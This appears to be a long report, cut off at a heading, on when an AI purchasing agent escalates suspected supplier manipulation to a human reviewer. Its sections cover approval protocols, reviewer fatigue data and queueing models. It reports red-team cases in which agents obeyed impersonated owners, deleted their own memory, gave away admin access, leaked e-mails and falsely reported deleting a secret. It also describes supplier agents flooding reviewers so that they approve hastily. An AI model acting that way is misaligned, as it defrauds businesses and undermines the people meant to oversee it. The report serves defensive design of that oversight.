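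The purchasing agent also needs something to tell the supplier. If it goes silent, an honest supplier may assume the deal is off. If it says that a buyer is reviewing the price, the supplier learns that someone else has the power to concede, which is the weakness Schelling described. The agent could instead say, "We will reply by 10 a.m. tomorrow," which reveals less and may get the deadline extended. Honest suppliers sometimes refuse extensions too, so a refusal is only weak evidence of manipulation.

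While the buyer decides, the agent should stop bargaining over this contract so that she isn't judging an outdated offer. When she approves, the harness compares the supplier's current terms with the ones she saw. If the supplier's agent has since added a delivery fee, her approval no longer applies and she has to review the new terms. The harness also checks that the mandate still allows the purchase and that nobody has already used the approval. The agent signs only after these checks pass. If she declines, she should say whether the agent may make a counteroffer or has to end the negotiation.

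### The case file

The buyer needs a case file that she can read quickly. For the valve contract, it might look like this:

| Entry | Valve contract |
|---|---|
| Proposed act | Sign a contract for 1,000 valves over 12 months at $83 each. The agent has not accepted. |
| Amount at stake | $83,000 in total. The contract saves $1,000 if the price rises as claimed and costs $8,000 extra if it doesn't. |
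| Trigger | The price is 11% above the last one paid, and the detector flagged the deadline. About 15% of flagged exchanges are manipulative. |
| Supplier's own words | "Our price rises 12% on Friday. This offer closes at 5 p.m. today." (Full conversation attached.) |
| Agent's summary | The supplier offers a fixed price ahead of a price rise that it says is coming. |
| Checked independently | Purchase records show a last price of $75. The supplier's public price list shows no coming change. Nobody has confirmed the rise with the supplier's staff. |
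| Deadlines | The supplier's is 5 p.m. today. The factory's is in five weeks, when its stock of valves runs out. |
| Options | Sign now. Decline and look for another supplier. Phone the supplier's sales manager. Wait until Friday, and pay $84 instead of $83 if the rise is real. |

The most useful entry is probably the factory's deadline. Waiting until Friday costs the manufacturer at most $1,000 if the supplier is telling the truth about its new price, while signing now could cost $8,000. The buyer can see that waiting risks less money without working out whether the supplier is lying. A request that read "Approve valve contract, $83,000? Offer ends 5 p.m." would have left out the information she needed to see this.

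The file keeps the supplier's messages apart from the agent's summary because an agent that believes a false claim may repeat it as fact, writing "prices will rise on Friday" instead of "the supplier says prices will rise on Friday". The two versions could easily lead the buyer to different decisions. The original messages let her catch this mistake, although they may also persuade her as they persuaded the agent. The file should also list what nobody has checked, since she might otherwise assume that everything was in order.

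### Pausing a task between agents

Existing protocols can carry parts of this handoff. The Agent2Agent protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a task can be in one of nine states, two of which pause the work until someone responds. An agent can pause because it needs information, such as the departure city for a flight, or because it needs authorisation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives human approval before a destructive action as an example of a pause for authorisation.

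The request for authorisation goes to the client, meaning whoever gave the agent the task. If the client is also an agent, it can pause its task and pass the request to its own client, and so on until the request reaches a person. This suits a purchasing agent that received its task from the manufacturer's own planning system.

If the supplier's agent started the exchange, it would be the client, so a purchasing agent that paused in this way would be asking the suspected manipulator for permission. It would normally also have to explain what authorisation it needed, which could reveal its suspicions. But the specification also lets an agent contact a person directly. The purchasing agent should do that, and leave its task with the supplier marked as "working".

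Agent2Agent leaves the meaning of an approval to the deployer. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes a working draft in which the protocol does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The draft also bars agents from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task unless another rule allows it. The manufacturer therefore has to decide whether the buyer's approval of $83 still counts after the supplier changes the delivery date.

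AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, lets an administrator mark certain tools as needing approval. When an agent tries to use one, the system stops it and sends a notification to a person's registered device, showing which agent is calling, what it is calling and which tool it is trying to use. The registered device helps establish who is answering. But if the purchasing agent tries to use the contract-signing tool, the notification doesn't show the buyer the price or the claim about Friday. AGNTCY proposes combining this function with Agent2Agent's pause so that the buyer would also see the goal she originally set, but she would still need the case file to judge the supplier's claim.

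### Asking the user through a tool

The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and lets a tool send the user a question. If the manufacturer's contract system is such a tool, it can require the buyer to confirm before it signs anything. The agent's software shows her the question, then repeats the original request with her answer attached. Because the question comes from the contract system, it appears even if the agent doesn't suspect manipulation.

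The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) explains how to tie the answer to the right request. The tool should attach a tamper-proof record that identifies the user, expires soon and contains a digest, or fingerprint, of the request's main details. If the agent returns the record with different details, the tool rejects it, so the agent can't use an approval for valves at $83 to buy them at $90. The record alone doesn't stop someone from using the same approval twice, so the contract system has to prevent that.

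The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets the tool show the buyer a form or send her to a web page. The agent's software handles answers given on a form but has no access to those given on a web page, so a web page makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over that software to forge an approval. But when the tool uses a web page, the "accept" it gets back means only that the buyer agreed to open the page. If a developer mistook this for approval, the contract would be signed before the buyer had read it.

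A supplier's catalogue can also be a tool, so the supplier may be able to send the buyer questions through the same channel. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now allows this only while the tool is handling a request from the user's side, and the buyer's software must show her which tool sent the question. She shouldn't have to rely on noticing the tool's name, so a company could block such questions from outside tools or send them to the agent instead.

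### Signed payments and saved states

Payment protocols can prove what a person authorised. In the September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user who is present cryptographically signs the exact basket and price, and a user who will be away signs limits for the agent beforehand. The card issuer can still demand a further check (a "step-up"), such as a confirmation in the user's banking app. For the valve contract, a signature would prove that the buyer agreed to pay $83, but not that the supplier had given her a true reason to agree.

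Frameworks for building agents provide a way to pause for a reviewer. LangGraph, for example, has a function that saves the agent's state and waits until someone provides an answer, for days if necessary. It then reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. If the agent had already messaged the supplier during that step, it may send the message again, so developers have to put such actions in a separate step. The framework doesn't choose the reviewer, write the case file or check whether the supplier has changed its offer in the meantime.

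### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

An agent that receives an approval has to know whether it came from the right person. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026, *Agents of Chaos*) gave six agents their own e-mail accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own computers. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

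The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent e-mails. Ash sent him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine e-mails.

Ash was more careful with requests it found suspicious. It refused to give one researcher information about other people and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused again. But in a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the name. It then followed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and to give away administrative access.

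A real attacker could have learned from Ash's refusal whom to impersonate, which is another reason a purchasing agent shouldn't tell a supplier who reviews its deals. The manufacturer's harness should recognise the buyer by her company login and keep a record of who she is outside any single conversation. The forged board minutes that fooled Claudius and its supervisor would also have failed such a check, because nobody had confirmed who sent them.

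Two agents, Doug and Mira, checked a suspicious message with their owner, Andy. A researcher had e-mailed them claiming to be the real Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's e-mail and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe this and asked Andy on Discord. They treated his reply, "I am still me, your creator", as proof. It was true, but an impostor in control of the account would have said the same. The agents also rejected every other proof of identity that the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts could not have convinced them. A company can avoid both problems by registering a second way to reach each reviewer in advance, such as a phone number.

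In another case, an agent asked its owner for guidance after it had complied. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira moved it. When the agents later compared notes, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira asked its owner, Andy, whether it should be more like Doug. Shapira and colleagues don't report an answer from him. Mira also decided then to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no record of this in its memory files, so it may not have followed the new rule. Even a good answer from a reviewer is of little use if the agent doesn't store it.

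When an owner gave an order, it could work immediately. Another researcher had used a privacy violation to pressure Ash into agreeing to leave the Discord server, and Ash had been promising to go for over an hour. Chris then told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that Ash should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately said it would stay.

The agents' own reports were sometimes wrong as well. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted a secret, but the e-mail containing the secret was still in the mailbox. Facts in a case file, such as "the agent has not accepted", should therefore come from the system's logs and not from the agent.

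These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The researchers let untrusted people message the agents, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on. Also, most of the attackers were people making demands, with no deal to negotiate. But a supplier's agent could send the same messages, and a purchasing agent can't avoid hearing from suppliers.

### When nobody answers

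Some deadlines will pass before the reviewer gets to the case. The table gives the average result of the manufacturer's flagged exchanges under each of four default actions. The reviewer is the same as before and catches 80% of manipulated deals.

| Default action | Average result |
|---|---|
| Accept | −$385 |
| Decline | $0 |
| Hold until the reviewer answers | $508 if the offer is still open, $0 if it has lapsed |
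| Accept a tenth of the order on the same terms | −$38 |

Accepting is the worst default for suspicious offers. If the reviewer were late for a fifth of the 58.5 daily alerts, automatically accepting those offers would cost about $4,500 a day more than declining them.

Holding is better than declining as long as some offers survive the wait. If half of them do, holding is worth about $254 on average. But offers with false deadlines should survive more often than offers with real ones, because a supplier that invented a deadline can keep the offer open. If every manipulative offer survived and only half of the honest ones did, the value of holding would fall to about $127, and about 27% of the offers the reviewer saw would be manipulative. The case file should therefore show when a "final" deadline has passed and the offer is still open, since this is a good reason to doubt the supplier.

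Buying less on the same terms only reduces the expected loss. The manufacturer would do better to reserve a smaller limit for purchases that don't depend on the suspicious claim. If the factory were about to run out of valves, the agent could buy about a month's supply, 80 valves at the current price of $75, and leave the contract to the buyer.

Holding a contract for a fixed time and then declining it if the reviewer hasn't responded is a safer general rule than accepting it by default. Accepting is usually worthwhile when a large contract needs approval only because of its size, since manipulation is then unlikely. But a default of "accept" would let large contracts through whenever the reviewer was busy, and a counterpart that knew about the default could try to stall until the deadline passed.

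The software also has to detect when the reviewer hasn't given an answer. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes a user who declines from one who closes the window without choosing, and suggests asking again later if the user closed the window. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them in, requires agents to treat any response they don't recognise as a cancellation. A purchasing system should likewise never treat silence or a garbled reply as consent.

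### When both sides escalate

The supplier's agent may have a reviewer too. Suppose the purchasing agent refers the valve contract to its buyer while the supplier's agent asks a sales manager whether it may offer $83. If each person answers in time in 80% of cases, independently of the other, both do so in 64%. In the other 36%, at least one agent falls back on its default action.

The two agents may not realise that they are each waiting for a person. If the supplier's agent contacts its manager privately, its task can stay marked as "working". According to Ghumare, an agent that sends a message over Agent2Agent waits by default until the other agent's task ends or is interrupted. The purchasing agent could therefore be stuck until its connection times out, unless it asked for an immediate response when it sent the message.

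The two people can also approve different offers. The buyer might accept $83 while the sales manager withdraws that offer and authorises $85. To prevent this, each version of the offer needs its own number, and neither company should be bound until both have approved the same version. Each offer should also stay open for longer than both reviews are likely to take, or every answer will arrive after the offer has expired and start another review. It may be quicker for the two agents to put their reviewers in touch, as long as each company finds the other's phone number in its own records.

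## Do people catch what is sent to them, and at what load?

A good case file helps only if the buyer reads it. Most research on how well people review such requests comes from programming and computer security, where reviewers judge commands or suspicious logins and don't face a seller trying to persuade them. The figures from that research are therefore only a rough guide to how well a purchasing reviewer would do, but they are the best available.

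### One dangerous command per tester

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's comparison of human testers with auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers and paid them to use Claude Code in a test environment, where they approved or refused its requests to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

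They refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If testers had made the final decision on the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, and had behaved the same way, they would have released 800 of them. That is a problem for anyone who wants people to have the final say. It is close to a worst case, because people would presumably look harder at a command if they knew a classifier had flagged it. But testers would also have added little as a second check on the commands that the classifier allowed, since they refused only six of those 116.

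Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers who saw the command early still approved it.

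The testers were working on somebody else's code, in an environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Programmers with their own files at risk might be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether the few who refused the dangerous command recognised the danger or just refused many commands.

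### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone isn't alarming, since most of the requests are probably harmless and should be approved. But Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The same people are evidently able to refuse an agent, so something about permission requests makes them approve.

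One possible explanation for the gap between 3% and 39% is that few commands deserve a refusal, whereas plans often need changing because the user wanted something slightly different. That alone could account for most of the gap, even if users read everything with equal care. It wouldn't explain why testers missed a clearly dangerous command, unless seeing so many harmless ones had also made them less attentive.

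*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether false alarms have that effect. At an American university, 51 volunteers played junior security analysts and judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities, such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% were false for the other, close to the manufacturer's figure of 85%.

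The median volunteer caught about 85% of the real attacks, both in the group that saw more false alarms and in the group that saw fewer. The average was lower in the group with more false alarms (69% against 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The effects on time and false accusations were clearer. Volunteers who saw more false alarms took about 40% longer, and only a third of the alarms that their median volunteer passed on as attacks were real, compared with 80% in the other group. One volunteer explained that they had passed on many doubtful cases so that no threat would go unnoticed.

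The paper contrasts this with an earlier study by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people got worse at spotting malicious e-mails as those e-mails became rarer, an effect that appeared when 99% of messages were harmless. A tester who met one dangerous command after 50 ordinary ones was near that extreme, but the manufacturer's reviewer is not, because about one in seven of her alerts is real. A detector that keeps the share of real alerts reasonably high may therefore help her stay attentive more than any training would.

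People are probably also more willing to refuse a request that seems important. A plan determines what the agent will do for the next hour, and the user will have to live with the result. A single command rarely seems to matter that much, and refusing it interrupts the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. That experience gives people less reason to refuse.

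The form of the request may also matter, because a plan is written in ordinary sentences, while a command can hide what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned approval requests off, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The form of the request is a weaker explanation for the testers' performance, because their commands were clearly dangerous.

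No single explanation fits all of this evidence, and plans differ from commands in all three respects at once. Like a plan, a supplier's contract is written in ordinary language, commits the company to something costly and comes up less often than a shell command, which is a reason to expect a purchasing reviewer to catch more than 13.6%. But a manipulative supplier writes its offer to persuade the reviewer, while nobody wrote the dangerous commands to persuade the testers.

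Asking too often also leads people to stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### What these catch rates would cost the manufacturer

The manufacturer's reviewer has to catch about 39% of manipulated deals to be better than automatic refusal. The testers caught 13.6%, while the student analysts caught well over 39%. The table applies the manufacturer's formula to both sets of results, keeping the cost of a review at $50. It assumes that the testers would have wrongly refused 5% of honest deals. The volunteers' average scores imply that they wrongly flagged about 23% of the false alarms.

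| Reviewer performs like | Catch rate | Honest deals refused | Average result per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer assumed so far | 80% | 5% | $508 |
| Volunteers who saw 86% false alarms | 69% | 23% | $220 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 5% | −$268 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 5% | −$310 |
| Testers after 50 requests | 5% | 5% | −$415 |

A reviewer who performed like the average tester would cost the manufacturer about $18,000 a day more than automatic refusal. If she performed like the testers did after 50 requests, the manufacturer would lose more than if it accepted every alert without review (a loss of $385 each), because the few deals she stopped would save less than the reviews cost.

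The volunteers are probably the better comparison for a buyer with a case file. They could check each alarm against a playbook of typical travel times between cities, and they knew their job was to find attacks. But their task took about 20 minutes, and individual catch rates in the group with more false alarms ranged from 29% to 100%. Someone who refuses 23% of honest deals must catch about 51% of manipulated ones to be worth consulting, so at least one volunteer would have fallen short. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found clear differences in how people oversaw a coding agent, and suggests that one threshold may not suit everyone. A company should therefore test its own reviewers before relying on a study's average.

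### Alert fatigue in security centres

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have faced this problem for decades. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines a centre as having alert fatigue when any of three measures exceeds what the centre can tolerate: how many alerts nobody investigates, how often analysts label harmless events as attacks, and how far analysts' accuracy falls during a shift. Analysts under pressure cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for the ones marked severe, or trusting the software's score, and a skilled attacker can exploit any of these habits.

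Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the load at a centre that protects an American supercomputing facility. Its network monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine. If the team had divided even the lowest daily total equally over an eight-hour shift, each member would have had about 11 seconds per alert. They didn't read every alert, and from 2020 software handled some automatically. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

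Most of the rest weren't mistakes by the software, though. Yang and colleagues attribute at least 27% to attacks that failed and 49% to "benign triggers", where the alert was correct but the event had a legitimate explanation. In interviews for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts had blamed benign triggers for most of what others called false alarms. In purchasing, a deadline can be a benign trigger, because honest suppliers set them too. Detecting deadlines more accurately wouldn't help, so the manufacturer would need to add other information, such as whether this supplier's earlier deadlines were real.

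More alerts don't guarantee that every attack will show up in them, either. Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks with the alert records, and four had left nothing there that could have revealed them.

Trained staff can do well on individual cases. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees made the right decision in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. They knew a researcher would ask for their reasons, which may have made them more careful than usual. The finding also suggests a risk for any company that wants its agent to learn from its reviewers, since the agent would be copying decisions that the reviewers can rarely justify correctly.

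It is unclear how much accuracy analysts lose over a real working day. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers 87 core studies, but only a few come from working centres, and its evidence that decision quality declines is mostly analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. The effect of alert volume on the people reading the alerts is less well documented than the volume itself, so the testers' drop from 17% to 5% is unusually valuable evidence despite its limits.

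### When more review lets more through

If each request makes the reviewer slightly worse at the next, asking her more often can make the whole system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A guard gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run, and sends the others to a person. The chance that she stops a dangerous action depends on her load, ℓ, meaning how many requests she has received so far:

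r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If her capacity, *C*, is 25, she stops every dangerous action among her first 25 requests. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, to 50% at the 50th and its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Dangerous actions can therefore get through because the guard never asked about them or because the reviewer was too tired to notice. When the guard asks about more actions, it misses fewer dangerous ones, but the reviewer misses more. Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, chosen to be difficult, and looked for the share the guard should ask about to let the least danger through.

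| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking about 64% of the actions lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, while asking about all of them lets through 57%. These rates are high partly because the guard does badly on these difficult cases.

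Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and presents the result as a reason to run a human study. If reliability falls steeply enough with load, some version of the result has to follow. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, and Anthropic's testers were far from that. Even which actions count as dangerous is debatable, because the labels are Turan's own, and three language models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed with each other only moderately.

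Still, the curve can help work out what a company would need to know. Suppose the manufacturer's reviewer has a capacity of 25 and follows the curve exactly. Over 58 alerts in random order, she would catch about 81% of manipulated deals, close to the 80% assumed so far. But from the 56th alert on, her catch rate would be below the 39% break-even, so the agent should refuse flagged deals without asking her.

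Suppose the manufacturer makes its detector more sensitive, so that it flags all ten manipulative exchanges instead of nine but doubles the number of alerts to 117. The reviewer's average catch rate would drop to about 50%, so she would stop about five manipulated deals a day, down from seven.

Turan's guard for the coding agent can only run an action or ask about it, whereas a purchasing agent can also decline. If the agent refuses whatever an overloaded reviewer has no time for, the overload needn't lead to more manipulated deals, but the company loses honest business. The model does suggest that a counterpart could attack the reviewer by overloading her on purpose.

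### Choosing which cases deserve her time

If the reviewer can't read everything, someone has to decide what she reads. Security centres often start with the alerts marked most severe. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful ranking on eight sets of alerts. The ranking raises an alert's score if the same machine has set off many alerts in a short time, especially of different types, or if the alert is rare and doesn't recur on a schedule.

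A randomly chosen real attack outranked a randomly chosen false alarm 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when the ranking used severity alone. Suppose the manufacturer's suspicion scores were equally good and followed bell curves of the same width. If the reviewer had time for only the top 20 of her 58.5 alerts, she would catch about eight of the nine manipulative exchanges with the better ranking, five or six with severity alone, and three by choosing at random. The signals are also easy to apply to the manufacturer's case. A supplier's agent that sets a deadline, changes its bank details and asks to move to private messages within one day has set off three different triggers, and deserves more attention than one that sets three deadlines.

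Reading the most suspicious cases first is right only if unread cases go ahead, as roughly happens in a security centre, where an ignored alert lets an attack continue. If the purchasing agent declines whatever the reviewer doesn't reach, the most suspicious cases are declined even without a review. A review is then most useful where neither accepting nor declining is clearly better, which for the manufacturer is at about an 11% chance of manipulation. With the 80% reviewer, a review there adds about $617 to the value of the best automatic choice, compared with about $158 at a 4% chance and about $135 at 30%.

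*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that automates this kind of choice for a team. One model estimates whether a case is fraudulent, and another predicts how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. An optimiser then assigns cases in batches to minimise the expected cost of mistakes without giving anyone more cases than they can handle. The second model can be trained on past cases that each have only one reviewer's decision, which is the data most companies have.

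DeCCaF was tested on bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent, so fraud was about as rare as manipulation is for the manufacturer. It cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. However, the nine fraud analysts were simulated, and DeCCaF assumes that a person performs as well on her fortieth case as on her first.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system designed mainly to account for reviewers' tiredness. It decides whether the person or the AI should judge the next case, based on the case's difficulty and how many cases the person has already handled. In its simulations, people's performance improves during a short warm-up, then declines towards a minimum, and resets at the next session. A system like this might judge a moderately hard case itself to save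 the reviewer for a harder one later.

FALCON beat methods that ignore fatigue at every division of work between person and machine. The cases were images, such as photographs and microscope slides, and the fatigue curves came from general psychological research. Nobody was trying to fool the system about which cases were hard. The manufacturer could still use a simple version without machine learning, sending its reviewer the closest calls in the morning and making the agent stricter about what it sends as the day goes on.

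### Designing the job around attention

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the reviewer's job needs to change because "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that someone who mostly watches a machine gets out of practice at the work, loses track of what is going on, and is least prepared to step in when it matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. After years of approving an agent's contracts instead of negotiating them, a buyer may no longer know what a good valve contract looks like.

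Several of their remedies would be easy to use in purchasing. The buyer could write down what she would pay before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor her. When she is about to approve a contract, the system could ask her what assumption she is relying on. For the valve contract, the answer is that the price really will rise on Friday, and she may notice that she hasn't checked. She could also negotiate some contracts herself. Reid and colleagues likewise advise reserving a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills.

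Other remedies are organisational. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, stop rewarding them for speed, and choose people who don't benefit when the agent's proposal goes through. A buyer whose bonus depends on the number of contracts signed, for example, has a reason to believe the supplier.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user something to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action, often in the middle of a plan she has to keep in her head. They say better explanations and logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because a tired person doesn't read explanations and a wrong explanation can mislead her. They argue convincingly that review is badly designed, but their case that redesign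 would fix it is less certain, because the paper collects promising measures from other fields without testing them on people reviewing agents. They acknowledge that users may also dislike the extra effort.

Reid and colleagues want the company to manage the load by capping how many reviews each person does in a given period at each level of risk. To see whether a reviewer is near her limit, the company would track how long requests wait, how many she decides in an hour, how long she looks at each, and how often she refuses. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. For the manufacturer, pausing could mean its agent stops seeking new quotes for parts the manufacturer won't need for months.

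None of those figures measures whether the reviewer is right, since a fast approval may mean that the reviewer was careless or that the case was easy. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend planting known bad cases among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. They also suggest having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with those that reviewers gave under normal load. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) presents a similar method from security research, which injects artificial attacks into a centre's work to measure its performance.

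A purchasing department can test its reviewer with one planted case a day, which adds less than 2% to her load and gives ten results in two working weeks. If her true catch rate were only 39%, she would have about a 1% chance of catching eight or more of the ten, so eight would be good evidence that she is worth consulting. Measuring how her performance changes through the day would take more cases, spread between the morning and the late afternoon. The harness must refuse to sign a planted contract even if she approves it.

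If the manufacturer judges her only on planted cases, she can get a perfect score by refusing every deal, so it also has to check what happens to honest ones. Cases that copy last year's tricks don't show whether she would recognise new ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a company could later use in performance reviews. They suggest that a missed case should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. If she still misses planted cases after that, the agent should refuse flagged deals until the manufacturer finds a better way to review them.

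## Does escalation survive a counterpart that triggers it on purpose?

Most of the reviewer's alerts so far have been side effects of ordinary trade, but a supplier's agent can also cause them deliberately. It might put a deadline on every quote, ask to move to private messages, or include a phrase that looks like an instruction in otherwise harmless offers. Sending each message takes the agent almost no effort, while the manufacturer's reviewer spends about five minutes on each alert.

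OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used security guides, calls this threat "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". In one scenario from OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), attackers pile up tasks and invent time pressure until reviewers rush their approvals. In another, they introduce inconsistencies until people lose trust in the review process. Those scenarios are hypothetical, but login systems already have a similar problem. Many ask the user to approve each login on a phone. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill note in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) that an attacker who can trigger these prompts may keep sending them until the user approves one.

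A counterpart that floods a reviewer with escalations may want to delay a decision, tire her so that a later case gets through, or annoy the company into switching escalation off. It could also attack her computer. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that an attacker who disables the reviewer's software takes away the information she needs to understand a case. One who cuts off her network may leave her unable to intervene. Ordinary network security can deal with much of this, but it won't stop a supplier from sending too many suspicious offers.

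### How a few extra alerts cause long delays

A supplier that only wants delay doesn't have to fool anyone. Over an eight-hour day, the manufacturer's 58.5 alerts arrive at about 7.3 an hour, and a reviewer who spends five minutes on each can clear 12 an hour. Suppose alerts arrive at random, her review times vary randomly around five minutes, and she takes cases in order. The average time from alert to decision is then

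time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

In a simple queueing model, if an overseer can handle 12 alerts an hour and 7.3 arrive, the average time from an alert's arrival to its resolution is 1 ÷ (12 − 7.3) hours, or about 13 minutes. Four more alerts an hour raise that average to 86 minutes.

| Extra alerts an hour | Average time to a decision | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes | 1% |
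| 2 | 22 minutes | 7% |
| 4 | 86 minutes | 50% |
| 5 | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

The delay rises so steeply because a reviewer with little spare time can't catch up after a few slow cases. These figures are long-run averages, though. If she started every morning with an empty queue, the average delay with four extra alerts an hour would be only about half an hour. It would climb towards 86 minutes over the following weeks if she carried unfinished cases over to the next day.

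Suppose every flagged quote expires after an hour and the agent declines any that expire. Once the queue had built up, the supplier's 32 extra messages a day would make the manufacturer lose about 23 honest deals a day, worth $23,000. The supplier might send them to make its competitors' quotes lapse, even if it had no bad contract of its own to push through.

### What delay does to the price

A supplier can also profit from delay without letting any deal lapse, because a buyer who can't wait has to accept a worse price. In a model the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns proposing how to split the gain from a deal, and each round of waiting makes the deal worth less to them. A side with a patience of 0.99 values a dollar in the next round at 99 cents now.

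Let *d*₁ be the buyer's patience and *d*₂ the supplier's. Suppose the buyer keeps a share *x* of the gain when it makes the offer, and the supplier keeps a share *y* when the supplier makes it. Each side offers the other just enough that waiting another round would be no better, so 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. If the buyer makes the first offer, its share is therefore

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) ÷ (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

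The buyer gets about 50% if both sides have a patience of 0.99, but about 17% if slow reviews cut the buyer's patience to 0.95 while the supplier's stays at 0.99. If the manufacturer would pay up to $80 for a valve and the supplier would accept as little as $70, that change raises the price from about $75 to $78.30, which adds roughly $3,300 to a contract for 1,000 valves.

In the model, the two sides agree on the first offer because each can foresee what they would lose by waiting. The supplier therefore doesn't have to carry out a flood, as long as the buyer knows that it could. The model requires each side to know the other's patience exactly, which is a strong assumption because real negotiators have to guess.

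The result also depends on delay hurting one side much more than the other. If slow reviews cut both sides' patience to 0.95, the buyer still gets about 51%. A factory running out of valves is badly hurt by delay, but one with five weeks of stock can wait at least as comfortably as a supplier that wants to close the sale. And if the manufacturer can also buy the same valve elsewhere for $76, the supplier can't push the price much above that, however long the queue.

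### Wearing the reviewer down

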